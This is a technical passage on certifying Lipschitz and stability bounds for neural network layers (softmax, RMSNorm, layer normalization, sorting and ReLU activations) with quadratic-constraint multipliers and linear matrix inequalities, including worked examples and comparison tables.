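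Their discrete-time example shows how the guarantees weaken as the gain $g$ of the linear part increases. The nonlinearity has slope between 0 and 1. The two right-hand columns give the bounds on the loop's gain that they found with simple multipliers:

| $g$ | Strongest guarantee found | Bound with nonnegative $h$ | Bound using oddness |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | finite incremental gain | 3.76 | 3.39 |
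| 0.7 | unique attracting response for inputs of period 3 or 5 | 5.73 | 4.69 |
| 0.8 | finite gain around every constant input | 10.96 | 7.07 |
| 0.9 | finite gain around every constant input | 121.28 | 12.42 |
| 1.0 | finite gain around zero | none | 31.74 |

Heath and colleagues then simulated the loop with a dead zone, a function that is zero for small inputs and has slope 1 beyond them. They drove the loop with a signal that repeated every five steps. At $g=0.7$ the output settled into a cycle of the same period. At $g=0.9$ it never settled, although the multipliers guarantee finite gain. The measured Lyapunov exponent was about 0.012. A positive exponent means that nearby trajectories separate exponentially, which indicates chaos.

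A continuous-time example from Fromion and Safonov fails less severely. Its multiplier guarantees finite gain, but under the input $\sin 2t$ the loop can settle into either of two oscillations, depending on its initial state. The linear part has gain 909 there, while a constant multiplier works only for gains below 20.77.

To guarantee a unique response for every possible period, suitable multipliers of Altshuller's type must exist for all periods, and Heath and colleagues prove that this happens only if the constant multiplier already works. A recurrent model that reads text receives inputs that are neither constant nor periodic. A Zames–Falb certificate can bound the average power of its response, but bounding the effect of changing one word requires an incremental constraint. Among the multipliers derived here from the potential and the Lipschitz constant, only constant weights, one for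 each token in each layer, give such a constraint.

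## Proofs from exact identities: structured multipliers

The multipliers so far use two facts about a layer, its convex potential and its Lipschitz constant. Each layer also satisfies some equations exactly. For example, softmax outputs always sum to one, so changes in them sum to zero. If an expression is zero for every input, so is its product with any other expression. The analyst may therefore add that product to the quadratic form with a weight of either sign.

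### Sorting layers

*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* built the first quadratic constraints of this kind, for GroupSort and Householder activations. GroupSort splits a vector into groups and sorts the entries within each group. MaxMin is the case with groups of two. Sorting rearranges numbers without changing them, so each group's outputs have the same sum as its inputs. For one group of $n$ entries, the paper uses the matrices

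$$T=\lambda I+\gamma\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,\qquad S=\tau\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,\qquad P=\nu\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,$$

where $\lambda\ge 0$ and the other three numbers may have either sign. (Only for sorting and Householder layers does $P$ have this meaning; elsewhere it is the centring matrix.) The constraint is

$$\Delta x^\top(T-2S)\,\Delta x+2\,\Delta x^\top(S+P)\,\Delta w-\Delta w^\top(T+2P)\,\Delta w\ \ge\ 0 .$$

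To prove it, write $s=\mathbf 1^\top\Delta x$ and $t=\mathbf 1^\top\Delta w$ and multiply out. The left side equals

$$\lambda\bigl(\|\Delta x\|^2-\|\Delta w\|^2\bigr)+(s-t)\bigl[(\gamma-2\tau)s+(\gamma+2\nu)t\bigr].$$

The first term is nonnegative because sorting never increases distances, and the second is zero because $s=t$. With several groups, each group gets its own four numbers.

The paper reports an empirical finding that in residual networks, where a copy of the input bypasses the layer, the solver could set either $S$ or $P$ to zero without loosening the bound, but not both. This factored form explains the finding. The three numbers $\gamma$, $\tau$ and $\nu$ enter only through the two coefficients in the bracket, so one of them is redundant. If $S$ and $P$ are both zero, the coefficients are equal and the second term becomes $\gamma(s^2-t^2)$, which enforces only $t=\pm s$.

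In a feedforward network the missing sign does not matter, because $\Delta w$ and $-\Delta w$ change the output by the same amount. The paper therefore drops $S$ and $P$ there, and the LMI splits into one small block per layer. With one hidden layer, the conditions are $W_1^\top TW_1\preceq L_{\text{net}}^2I$ and $W_2^\top W_2\preceq T$.

The sign of $\Delta w$ matters when a bypass also carries the input to the output. For example, $y=\mathbf 1^\top\mathrm{MaxMin}(x)-\mathbf 1^\top x$ is zero for every $x$. With $S=P=0$, the constraint allows $\Delta w=-\Delta x$, which for $\Delta x=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ would change $y$ by $2\sqrt2$ in magnitude. The best bound is therefore $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$. With $\lambda=\tau=0$, $\gamma=-1$ and $\nu=1$, the form becomes $-(s-t)^2$, which cancels the squared output change and gives a bound of zero.

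For a unit vector $v$, the Householder activation returns $x$ if $v^\top x>0$ and the reflection $(I-2vv^\top)x$ otherwise. Only the component along $v$ changes, from $v^\top x$ to $|v^\top x|$, so $(I-vv^\top)\Delta w=(I-vv^\top)\Delta x$. The matrix $I-vv^\top$ therefore replaces $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ in $T$, $S$ and $P$. The activation is 1-Lipschitz because the absolute values of two numbers never differ by more than the numbers themselves. The required equalities, which the paper verifies case by case, all follow from this decomposition.

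For one Householder group, Vahedi Noori and colleagues characterize every valid quadratic constraint on a single input and its output. The quadratic form must be nonnegative on both linear pieces, $w=x$ and $w=(I-2vv^\top)x$, which gives two semidefinite conditions. The incremental case, worked out here, is equally simple. Any $\Delta x$ and $\Delta w$ that agree perpendicular to $v$ and satisfy $|v^\top\Delta w|\le|v^\top\Delta x|$ occur for some pair of inputs. By the S-lemma, every valid incremental constraint is then the sum of a nonnegative multiple of the Lipschitz inequality, products of the identity with linear terms, and a form that is nonnegative everywhere. The last part never helps the solver, so the Lipschitz property and the identity together contain everything that incremental quadratic constraints can use.

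### Outputs with a fixed sum

The corresponding identity for softmax is $\mathbf 1^\top\Delta w=0$, where $w$ now stands for the vector of softmax weights. Layer normalization satisfies it too, before its gain and bias, because centring makes the outputs sum to zero. For any vectors $a$ and $b$,

$$(\mathbf 1^\top\Delta w)\,(a^\top\Delta x+b^\top\Delta w)=0,$$

and the second factor may also contain signals from other layers. The term $s\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ in the earlier multiplier $\lambda I+s\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ is one such product.

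In the solver, the single term $-\mu(\mathbf 1^\top\Delta w)^2$ can replace all these products without loss. Finsler's lemma states that if a quadratic form is negative at every nonzero $z$ with $c^\top z=0$, then subtracting $\mu(c^\top z)^2$ for a large enough $\mu$ makes it negative at every nonzero $z$.

The analyst can also build the identity into the weights without adding an unknown. Since the outputs have a fixed sum, replacing the next matrix $W_2$ by $W_2P$, where $P$ is again the centring matrix, changes the network's output only by a constant. Both layers also ignore a constant added to all inputs, so $PW_1$ can replace the preceding matrix $W_1$. The component of $\Delta w$ along $\mathbf 1$ then appears in the one-weight LMI only as a negative square, so including the identity separately would not improve the result.

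If the analyst leaves the weights as they are, the identity can make the bound much tighter. Suppose an attention head reads two tokens with fixed values 100 and 101, so its output is $100p_1+101p_2$. Only the difference between the values affects the sensitivity, because the attention weights sum to one. The cocoercivity inequality with one weight and $L=\tfrac12$ doesn't include this fact, and it bounds the sensitivity to the two scores by $\tfrac12\|(100,101)\|\approx71$. Centring the values gives $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and lowers the bound to the exact constant, $\sqrt2/4\approx0.354$.

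Learned gains can have a similar effect after layer normalization. If the next matrix is $(1,1)$ and the gains are $(1,\,1.2)$, the combined matrix is $(1,\,1.2)$, with norm 1.56. Centring it gives $(-0.1,\,0.1)$, with norm 0.141, so the bound falls by a factor of 11, from $1.56/\sqrt\varepsilon$ to the exact value $0.141/\sqrt\varepsilon$.

The identity does not improve the bound if the rows of $W_2$ and the columns of $W_1$ already sum to zero, or if the bound is already exact. The bound was exact for the one-input softmax network, where a single weight recovered the Lipschitz constant $\tfrac14$ even though neither matrix was centred.

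Ataei uses the same identity in a different kind of relaxation, which treats products of attention weights and token perturbations as new variables. Ataei multiplies the equation $\sum_ja_j=1$ by each weight and each perturbation. The resulting equations tighten the relaxation but leave the semidefinite program without a strictly feasible point, which interior-point solvers rely on. Ataei recommends using the sum to eliminate one attention weight, which removes this particular difficulty.

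### RMSNorm as one repeated gain

RMSNorm has no fixed sum. Without its learned gain, however, it multiplies the whole input by one positive number:

$$w=\delta x,\qquad \delta=\frac1{\sqrt{\|x\|^2/n+\varepsilon}},\qquad 0<\delta\le L=\frac1{\sqrt\varepsilon}.$$

The number $\delta$ depends on $x$ but is the same for every coordinate. Robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with uncertain systems, has long studied such *repeated gains*. Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints, Part I*, brought nonlinearities, time variations and uncertain parameters into one framework, and the multipliers for repeated gains carry over to RMSNorm by direct substitution. For every positive semidefinite matrix $D$ and every skew matrix $G$, meaning $G^\top=-G$,

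$$w^\top D(Lx-w)=\delta(L-\delta)\,x^\top Dx\ge 0,\qquad x^\top Gw=\delta\,x^\top Gx=0 .$$

The second expression vanishes because $x^\top Gx$ equals its own negative.

*Revisiting and Generalizing the Dual Iteration for Static and Robust Output-Feedback Synthesis* (2020) combines the two families in one multiplier. For a gain in $[0,1]$ it uses

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&H^\top\\H&-H-H^\top\end{bmatrix},\qquad H+H^\top\succ0 .$$

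The symmetric part of $H$ corresponds to $D$, and the skew part corresponds to $G$. The gain in that paper blends two controllers, but the algebra is the same.

$D$ may be a full matrix for RMSNorm. *Stability and performance analysis of linear positive systems with delays* (2017) states that the scaling matrix for an uncertain system has to commute with the uncertain block, and RMSNorm's block is $\delta I$, which commutes with every matrix. An elementwise layer has a separate gain in each coordinate, so its block is $\mathrm{diag}(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n)$, and only diagonal matrices commute with it when the gains differ.

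No other quadratic constraints on a single input and its output can help. RMSNorm produces every gain between 0 and $L$, in every direction of $x$. (The endpoints are limits, which makes no difference to a continuous form.) A matrix $M$ therefore defines a valid constraint exactly if

$$\begin{bmatrix}I\\ \delta I\end{bmatrix}^\top M\begin{bmatrix}I\\ \delta I\end{bmatrix}\succeq0\quad\text{for all }\delta\in[0,L].$$

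Every such $M$ is the sum of a $D$ term, a $G$ term and a positive semidefinite matrix, by a known factorization theorem for matrix polynomials in one variable.

The skew term can succeed where $D$ alone fails. At width 2, let a network feed RMSNorm's output back to its input as

$$Lx=2\,(w_1-w_2,\;w_1+w_2).$$

This feedback turns $w$ by 45 degrees. RMSNorm never turns a vector, so the origin is the only equilibrium. With $G=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{bmatrix}$, the proof takes one line:

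$$0=L\,x^\top Gw=L(x_1w_2-x_2w_1)=-2\|w\|^2 .$$

A proof with $D$ alone would need $w^\top D(Lx-w)$ to be negative for all nonzero $w$. But the matrix of this form has the same trace as $D$, which is positive, so the form is positive for some $w$. Such a proof would also cover complex gains $\delta$, and the equations have nonzero solutions for two of those. The identity $x^\top Gw=0$ excludes those two gains because it requires a real gain.

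Some results from robust control don't carry over to RMSNorm. *Stability analysis by dynamic dissipation inequalities* (2018) shows that, for one repeated real parameter that stays constant in time, the stability test is exact if $D$ and $G$ may be filters. But RMSNorm's gain changes whenever the length of its input vector changes. A filter would compare signals from times with different gains, so $D$ and $G$ must be constant matrices. Each token in a transformer also needs its own $D$ and $G$, because each token has its own $\delta$.

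A proven limit on the input tightens the constraint. If the input's root mean square is at most $\rho$, the gain is at least $\alpha=1/\sqrt{\rho^2+\varepsilon}$, and $(w-\alpha x)^\top D(Lx-w)\ge0$ holds.

### A loop that one weight cannot certify

Separate weights can make the difference between a proof for every loop in a family and a proof for almost none of them. Consider

$$x^+=A\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x),\qquad A=\begin{bmatrix}0&a\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad a>0,$$

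where $x^+$ is the state at the next step. After one step the second coordinate is zero, and after two steps the whole state is zero. The loop is therefore stable for every $a$.

Try to prove this with $T=\lambda I$ and a quadratic stored energy $V$. For $a<2\sqrt\varepsilon$ it works, with $V(x)=x_1^2+\kappa x_2^2$ for a suitably large $\kappa$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ the limit is about 0.0063. To see why the proof can't go further, replace RMSNorm by the linear map

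$$w=\frac L2\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}x .$$

Its matrix is symmetric with eigenvalues 0 and $L$, so this map, like RMSNorm, is the gradient of a convex potential, and it has the same Lipschitz constant. It therefore satisfies every constraint that the analyst derived from those two facts. In the loop it gives $x_1^+=\tfrac{aL}2(x_1+x_2)$ and $x_2^+=0$, so every step after the first multiplies $x_1$ by $aL/2$. The state stops shrinking at $a=2/L=2\sqrt\varepsilon$ and grows for larger $a$. The map also satisfies the Zames–Falb constraints, so adding Zames–Falb filters does not help.

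RMSNorm differs from the linear map in one respect. The linear map turns the input $(1,0)$ towards $(1,1)$, and RMSNorm can't do that. A diagonal $D$ includes this information. Take

$$V(x)=x_1^2+2a^2L^2x_2^2,\qquad D=\mathrm{diag}\Bigl(\frac1{L^2},\,a^2\Bigr).$$

Multiplying out gives

$$\begin{aligned}V(x^+)-V(x)+2w^\top D(Lx-w)=&-\Bigl(x_1-\frac{w_1}L\Bigr)^2-\frac{w_1^2}{L^2}\\&-a^2L^2x_2^2-a^2(Lx_2-w_2)^2 .\end{aligned}$$

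The right side is negative unless $x$ and $w$ are both zero. The multiplier term is nonnegative for RMSNorm, so $V$ falls at every step for every value of $a$.

For loops of the form $x^+=A\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$, this method is essentially exact. Suppose every eigenvalue of $A$ is smaller than $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in absolute value. By a standard result on linear systems, some positive definite $Q$ then satisfies $L^2A^\top QA\prec Q$. With $V(x)=x^\top Qx$,

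$$V(x^+)=\delta^2x^\top A^\top QAx\le L^2x^\top A^\top QAx<V(x)\quad\text{for } x\ne0,$$

and $D=Q/L^2$ is the corresponding multiplier. If some eigenvalue is larger than $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the origin is unstable, because RMSNorm divides small inputs by almost exactly $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The matrix in the example has only zero eigenvalues, which is why $a$ can be arbitrarily large.

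This also limits the class's practical use. With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the eigenvalues of $A$ must stay below about 0.0032. With the learned gains included in $A$, a recurrent network with weights of ordinary size would usually exceed this. Its origin is then unstable, and any stable equilibrium is elsewhere.

### Other equilibria and pairs of inputs

Let two inputs $x$ and $x'$ have gains $\delta$ and $\delta'$. The difference of their outputs is

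$$\Delta w=\delta'x'-\delta x=\delta\,\Delta x+(\delta'-\delta)\,x' .$$

If $x=0$, then $\Delta x=x'$, and the two terms sum to $\delta'\Delta x$, a positive multiple of $\Delta x$. For any other reference $x$, the change in gain adds a component along $x'$, which need not be parallel to $\Delta x$.

A Lipschitz bound has to cover every pair of inputs, so only $D=\lambda I$ remains from the whole class. The counterexamples already ruled out every other $D$. For $G$, the earlier move from $(10,10)$ to $(21,20)$ gives $\Delta x_1\Delta w_2-\Delta x_2\Delta w_1\approx-0.51$, and swapping the two coordinates in both inputs changes the sign. The solver can't use this expression because it is neither zero nor limited to one sign.

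A stability proof about a known equilibrium $x^\ast$ keeps more. Let $u=x-x^\ast$ be the deviation, let $w^\ast$ be the output at equilibrium, and let $\delta$ now be the gain at $x$. Then

$$w-w^\ast=\delta u+(\delta-\delta^\ast)\,x^\ast,$$

where $\delta^\ast$ is the gain at $x^\ast$. The extra term points along $x^\ast$. Perpendicular to $x^\ast$, the layer still multiplies every component of the deviation by the same positive number. The constraints therefore remain valid for every positive semidefinite $D$ with $Dx^\ast=0$ and every skew $G$ with $Gx^\ast=0$:

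$$(w-w^\ast)^\top D\bigl(Lu-(w-w^\ast)\bigr)\ge0,\qquad u^\top G(w-w^\ast)=0 .$$

The analyst can add them to the cocoercivity inequality, which holds about any equilibrium.

For $x^\ast=(10,0,0)$, for example, the combined weights $\mathrm{diag}(\lambda,\,\lambda+d_2,\,\lambda+d_3)$ are valid for any nonnegative $d_2$ and $d_3$. If no entry of $x^\ast$ is zero, no nonzero diagonal $D$ satisfies $Dx^\ast=0$, so this construction gives only matrices that couple coordinates. At $x^\ast=(10,10)$, it allows multiples of $\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix}$. These matrices depend on the direction of $x^\ast$, so the analyst must know the equilibrium before setting up the LMI.

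### Layer normalization on centred inputs

Without its gain and bias, layer normalization multiplies the centred input by one positive number: $w=\delta Px$, with $\delta=1/\sqrt{\|Px\|^2/n+\varepsilon}$. The RMSNorm constraints hold with $Px$ in place of $x$:

$$w^\top D(LPx-w)\ge0,\qquad (Px)^\top Gw=0 .$$

Here $D$ may again be any positive semidefinite matrix, including a diagonal one with unequal weights, and $G$ may be any skew matrix. The $P$ in the first constraint is essential, because without it the shift argument from the counterexamples would rule out unequal diagonal weights.

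These constraints hold about every equilibrium whose entries are all equal, because centring maps such an equilibrium to zero. About any other equilibrium, the analyst keeps only the matrices $D$ and $G$ that satisfy $DPx^\ast=0$ and $GPx^\ast=0$. For incremental constraints, as with RMSNorm, only a multiple of the identity matrix and products with the sum identity remain.

The loop $x^+=A\,\mathrm{LN}(x)$ has the same stability test as before, with $PAP$ in place of $A$. If all eigenvalues of $PAP$ are below $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in absolute value, a suitable $D$ proves stability. For example, if $A=\mathbf 1v^\top$ for some vector $v$, all coordinates of $Ax$ are equal, so $PAP=0$ and the loop is stable however large $v$ is. With RMSNorm in place of layer normalization, the relevant matrix is $A$ itself, which has the eigenvalue $v^\top\mathbf 1$, and the origin is unstable if $|v^\top\mathbf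 1|>\sqrt\varepsilon$.

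## Proofs by checking extreme cases: full-block multipliers

Each constraint so far came from a property that someone had noticed about a layer, such as its potential, a fixed sum or a common gain. One can also start from the layer's Jacobians and let the solver search over all the quadratic forms that they permit. Between any two inputs, the output changes by $\Delta w=J\,\Delta x$, where $J$ is the Jacobian averaged along the segment that joins them. Take a symmetric $2n\times2n$ matrix $Q$ with $n\times n$ blocks $Q_{11}$, $Q_{12}$, $Q_{12}^\top$ and $Q_{22}$. Then

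$$\begin{bmatrix}\Delta x\\ \Delta w\end{bmatrix}^\top Q\begin{bmatrix}\Delta x\\ \Delta w\end{bmatrix}=\Delta x^\top F(J)\,\Delta x,\qquad F(J)=\begin{bmatrix}I\\J\end{bmatrix}^\top Q\begin{bmatrix}I\\J\end{bmatrix}.$$

If $F(J)\succeq0$ for every averaged Jacobian $J$, then $Q$ gives a valid incremental constraint and is a *full-block multiplier*. In *Simultaneous state and exogenous input estimation for nonlinear systems*, Chakrabarty, Buzzard and colleagues (2015) call any $Q$ that gives such a constraint an incremental multiplier matrix, and their cases include maps whose derivatives lie in a polytope.

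The earlier multiplier $T$ is the special case $Q_{11}=0$, $Q_{12}=T$, $Q_{22}=-2T$, for a layer with Lipschitz constant 1. For softmax and the normalizations, $T$ could hardly vary, but letting the other entries of $Q$ vary restores some freedom.

### From infinitely many Jacobians to a finite list

A layer has infinitely many Jacobians, so the condition can't go to a solver as it stands. Suppose that all of them lie in a polytope with extreme points $J_1,\dots,J_K$, and that $Q_{22}\preceq0$. Any $J$ in the polytope is a weighted average $\sum_k\alpha_kJ_k$. Multiplying out gives

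$$F(J)-\sum_k\alpha_kF(J_k)=-\sum_k\alpha_k(J_k-J)^\top Q_{22}(J_k-J)\succeq0 .$$

So if $F(J_k)\succeq0$ at the $K$ extreme points, then $F(J)\succeq0$ everywhere in the polytope. The solver has to check $K$ matrix inequalities, all affine in $Q$.

The same calculation shows that when $Q_{22}\preceq0$, averaging the Jacobian $J$ along a segment preserves $F(J)\succeq0$. The constraint is therefore valid if and only if $F(J)\succeq0$ for the Jacobian at every input. The condition is necessary because two inputs can approach each other in any direction.

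Requiring $Q_{22}\preceq0$ costs nothing in a feedforward network. With one hidden layer, the LMI for a bound $L_{\text{net}}$ is

$$\begin{bmatrix}W_1^\top Q_{11}W_1-L_{\text{net}}^2I & W_1^\top Q_{12}\\ Q_{12}^\top W_1 & Q_{22}+W_2^\top W_2\end{bmatrix}\preceq0 ,$$

and its lower right block forces $Q_{22}\preceq-W_2^\top W_2$. In deeper networks, later layers add terms of the form $A^\top Q_{11}A$ to that block. These are positive semidefinite, because the Jacobians of softmax, the normalizations and ReLU can all come arbitrarily close to zero, and $F(0)=Q_{11}$.

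For one hidden layer, we can even choose $Q$ by hand. If $W_1$ is invertible, set

$$Q_{11}=L_{\text{net}}^2(W_1W_1^\top)^{-1},\qquad Q_{12}=0,\qquad Q_{22}=-W_2^\top W_2 .$$

The left side of the LMI becomes zero, and $F(J)\succeq0$ means that $\|W_2JW_1\|\le L_{\text{net}}$. (A limiting argument covers other $W_1$.) The best full-block bound is therefore the largest of the $K$ norms $\|W_2J_kW_1\|$, which can be computed without a semidefinite program. All of its looseness comes from polytope points that aren't Jacobians of the layer. In deeper networks and feedback loops, the solver still has to search for $Q$ because the layers' constraints interact.

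### The elementwise precedent

For an elementwise layer with $n$ units and slopes in $[0,1]$, the averaged Jacobians are the diagonal matrices with entries in $[0,1]$. These matrices form a cube with $2^n$ corners, which are the matrices with only zeros and ones on the diagonal. For 20 units, the cube has more than a million corners.

Fetzer calls the corner test with $Q_{22}\prec0$ the convex relaxation, and also gives a weaker requirement for elementwise layers, that the diagonal entries of $Q_{22}$ be negative. This is enough because $F$ is then concave in each slope separately, and one can move to a corner one coordinate at a time. Zero entries also work. For example, the ReLU inequality of Vahedi Noori and colleagues, $(\Delta v_i-\Delta v_j)^2+2\Delta w_i\Delta w_j\ge0$, has an indefinite $Q_{22}$ with a zero diagonal, but it holds at every corner. Fetzer also describes a sequence of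 increasingly large relaxations, based on a theorem of Pólya, that reaches every strictly valid $Q$ at some finite step, though the step a given problem needs is not known in advance.

Biertümpfel, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the whole set with finitely many conditions and no restriction on $Q_{22}$ in *An Exact, Finite Dimensional Representation for Full-Block, Circle Criterion Multipliers*. (The circle criterion is the classical stability test for functions whose graphs lie between two lines.) They observe that increments of ReLU produce every gain in $[0,1]$. For a change $v_i>0$ and such a gain $\gamma_i$, the inputs $\gamma_iv_i$ and $(\gamma_i-1)v_i$ differ by $v_i$, and their ReLU outputs differ by $\gamma_iv_i$. Negative changes work the same way with the signs reversed. A $Q$ is therefore valid for all slopes in $[0,1]$ if and only if it is a valid incremental constraint for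 ReLU.

ReLU is linear once the signs of its inputs are known. Two inputs of width $n$ have $4^n$ combinations of signs, and for each combination the quadratic form depends only on the $2n$ absolute values. The form must be nonnegative whenever those values are nonnegative, a property called *copositivity*. This gives $4^n$ copositivity conditions, each on a $2n \times 2n$ matrix.

Copositivity is hard to check in general, so solvers use a sufficient test in which they try to write the matrix as the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with nonnegative entries. A theorem guarantees that this test is exact for matrices with at most four rows. The matrices used by Biertümpfel and colleagues have $2n$ rows, so the theorem guarantees exactness only up to $n=2$. They state that the test is exact up to $n=4$, which the theorem does not support. The bounds are still valid for larger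 $n$.

Their example is a feedback loop with three nonlinearities. Diagonal multipliers bound its gain by 11.49, the corner test with $Q_{22}\prec0$ by 7.844, and the copositivity conditions by 6.050. The copositivity bound is 23% lower than the corner test's, but took 0.336 seconds to compute instead of 0.163.

This last improvement depends on the nonlinearity's output reaching its own input within the same time step, as it does in the example. Their stability theorem assumes this doesn't happen. Under that assumption, the LMI forces $Q_{22}\prec0$, by the same argument as for feedforward networks, and the corner test then gives the same bound as the exact set.

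### Softmax as a weighted graph

Softmax has a much shorter list of extreme cases than an elementwise layer of the same width. Write $b_{ij}=e_i-e_j$. The softmax Jacobian is a sum over pairs of coordinates:

$$J=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top=\sum_{i<j}p_ip_j\,b_{ij}b_{ij}^\top .$$

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) presents this identity as a formula for the variance, $u^\top Ju=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}p_ip_j(u_i-u_j)^2$. This makes $J$ the *Laplacian* of a graph whose nodes are the coordinates, where the edge between $i$ and $j$ has weight $p_ip_j$.

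Since $p_i+p_j\le1$, no edge weighs more than $\tfrac14$. The total weight is $\tfrac12(1-\|p\|^2)$, which is below $\tfrac12$. Both limits survive averaging along a segment.

The simplest enclosing polytope keeps only two facts, that the edge weights are nonnegative and that they add up to at most $\tfrac12$. Its extreme points are the zero matrix and $\tfrac12b_{ij}b_{ij}^\top$ for each pair, so there are $1+n(n-1)/2$ of them. The solver has to impose $Q_{11}\succeq0$ and, for every pair,

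$$Q_{11}+\tfrac12\bigl(Q_{12}b_{ij}b_{ij}^\top+b_{ij}b_{ij}^\top Q_{12}^\top\bigr)+\tfrac14\bigl(b_{ij}^\top Q_{22}b_{ij}\bigr)b_{ij}b_{ij}^\top\succeq0 .$$

The polytope contains the matrices $\tfrac12b_{ij}b_{ij}^\top$, which have norm 1, while no softmax Jacobian has a norm above $\tfrac12$. With $W_1=W_2=I$, the full-block bound is therefore 1, whereas the single weight gives the exact value $\tfrac12$. Adding the cocoercivity inequality with its own weight $\lambda$ avoids this loss, and the result is valid because sums of valid constraints are valid.

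Also limiting each edge weight to $\tfrac14$ gives a smaller polytope. Its extreme points have at most two edges, each of weight $\tfrac14$, and the largest norm drops to $\tfrac34$. But the number of extreme points grows like $n^4/8$.

For one hidden layer, the full-block bound from the simple polytope is

$$L_{\text{net}}=\tfrac12\max_{i<j}\|W_2b_{ij}\|\,\|b_{ij}^\top W_1\| .$$

If the network can produce every possible set of scores, this bound is at most twice the true constant at every width, because the Jacobian approaches $\tfrac14b_{ij}b_{ij}^\top$ when scores $i$ and $j$ are equal and far larger than the rest, and this limit achieves half of the bound.

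The single weight has no such guarantee. With 128 scores, let $u$ have 64 entries equal to $1$ and 64 equal to $-1$, and let $f(t)=u^\top\mathrm{softmax}(tu)$. The slope of $f$ is the variance of the entries of $u$ under the softmax weights, which is at most 1 and equals 1 at $t=0$. Cocoercivity allows $\Delta w=\tfrac12\Delta x$, which would change the output by $\tfrac12\|u\|^2=64$ per unit of $t$, so the bound with one weight is 64. The polytope bound is 2.

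One weight does badly here because it measures changes by their Euclidean length, which grows with the number of scores that move. Softmax responds to how far the scores move relative to one another. Ataei proves an inequality with the right scaling: the absolute changes of the softmax weights add up to at most half the range of $\Delta x$, meaning its largest entry minus its smallest. Because the weight changes also sum to zero, a short calculation gives

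$$L_{\text{net}}\le\tfrac14\,\max_{i<j}\|W_2b_{ij}\|\;\max_{k<l}\|b_{kl}^\top W_1\| ,$$

which is exactly 1 in the example. It is the exact constant whenever one pair attains both maxima and the network can produce any scores. Ataei's inequality isn't quadratic, so it can bound a single softmax directly but can't join an LMI as it is.

### One gain for each pair of scores

The graph form also leads to a diagonal multiplier. For each pair, introduce the signal $s_{ij}=\Delta x_i-\Delta x_j$ and the response $q_{ij}=a_{ij}s_{ij}$, where $a_{ij}$ is the averaged edge weight. Then

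$$\Delta w=\sum_{i<j}q_{ij}\,b_{ij},\qquad q_{ij}\bigl(\tfrac14s_{ij}-q_{ij}\bigr)\ge0 .$$

Each pair behaves like a scalar gain between 0 and $\tfrac14$ and may have its own nonnegative weight. In this form, softmax is an elementwise layer between two fixed matrices. This adds $n(n-1)/2$ channels, which increases both the number of weights and the size of the LMI.

With three scores, these weights can give a tight bound where a single weight can't. Take the scores $(t,-t,10)$ and let the output be the third softmax weight. The first score affects the output through the gain $a_{13}$, and the second through $a_{23}$. These effects oppose each other because the two scores move in opposite directions, so the output changes by $(a_{23}-a_{13})\Delta t$, which is at most $\tfrac14|\Delta t|$ in size. Weights of 1 on both channels prove this bound. The true slope comes within about $10^{-9}$ of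 $\tfrac14$ near $t=-10$, where the second and third scores tie. A single weight gives a bound of 0.289, even after centring the output matrix.

With many scores the pair gains alone are useless, because they omit the limit on the total edge weight. If every gain were $\tfrac14$ at once, $J$ would have norm $n/4$. The two examples show how differently the constraints can perform:

| Constraint | 128 scores, entries $\pm1$ | Scores $(t,-t,10)$ |
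|---|---:|---:|
| One weight | 64 | 0.289 |
| Simple polytope | 2 | 0.5 |
| Pair gains alone | 4,096 | 0.25 |
| Ataei's range inequality | 1 | 0.5 |
| True constant | 1 | 0.25 |

A solver can use the first three together, and the combined bound is never worse than the best of them.

### Known score ranges

Most edge weights are far below their limits when attention concentrates on a few tokens. If the analyst can prove an interval for every score, Ataei gives the exact interval for each softmax weight in closed form. For example, $p_j$ is smallest when score $j$ is at the lower end of its interval and all the other scores are at their upper ends.

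If the first of four scores lies in $[5,6]$ and the others lie in $[0,1]$, then $p_1\ge1/(1+3e^{-4})\approx0.948$. The total edge weight is at most $\tfrac12(1-p_1^2)\approx0.051$, so the extreme points shrink by a factor of ten. The polytope is still too large, but by a factor of about 1.5 instead of two. It allows norms up to 0.101, while the largest norm of a softmax Jacobian for these scores is about 0.066. Nair's bound, twice the largest $p_i(1-p_i)$, gives 0.099.

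For the pair gains, differences between scores matter more than the scores themselves. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are always at least $d$ apart, with the same one ahead, then

$$p_ip_j\le\frac{1}{2+2\cosh d},$$

and a gap of 3 lowers the limit from $0.25$ to $0.045$. Separate intervals can hide such a gap. If $x_1$ ranges over $[3,13]$ and $x_2$ over $[0,10]$ but they always move together, the intervals allow a tie that never happens. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) therefore tracks the differences directly and gets tighter softmax ranges. A proven lower limit on an edge weight helps as well, because the gain then lies in a narrower interval.

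Checking extreme cases also bounds the softmax output itself when each score lies in a known interval. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) minimizes $c^\top p$ over the box formed by these intervals. The objective is monotone in each score when the others are fixed, so the minimum is at a corner. Sorting the entries of $c$ leaves only $n+1$ of the $2^n$ corners to check. The minimum is the tightest lower bound that can be derived from the intervals and $c$ alone. On small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using 16 image patches as tokens, this raised the share of certified images from 20.3% to 77.8% at a pixel perturbation of 0.03. The result bounds output values, so it can supply ranges for later layers, but it isn't an incremental constraint.

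All of this assumes the scores are linear functions of the input. In attention, each score is a product of a query and a key, and both may depend on the perturbed tokens. Ataei proves that when the query is fixed, the exact worst case for a head can be computed in polynomial time for common input sets. When the query and key both vary within boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. Better multipliers for softmax can't remove this difficulty, because it comes from the query-key products.

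### Why normalization has no finite list

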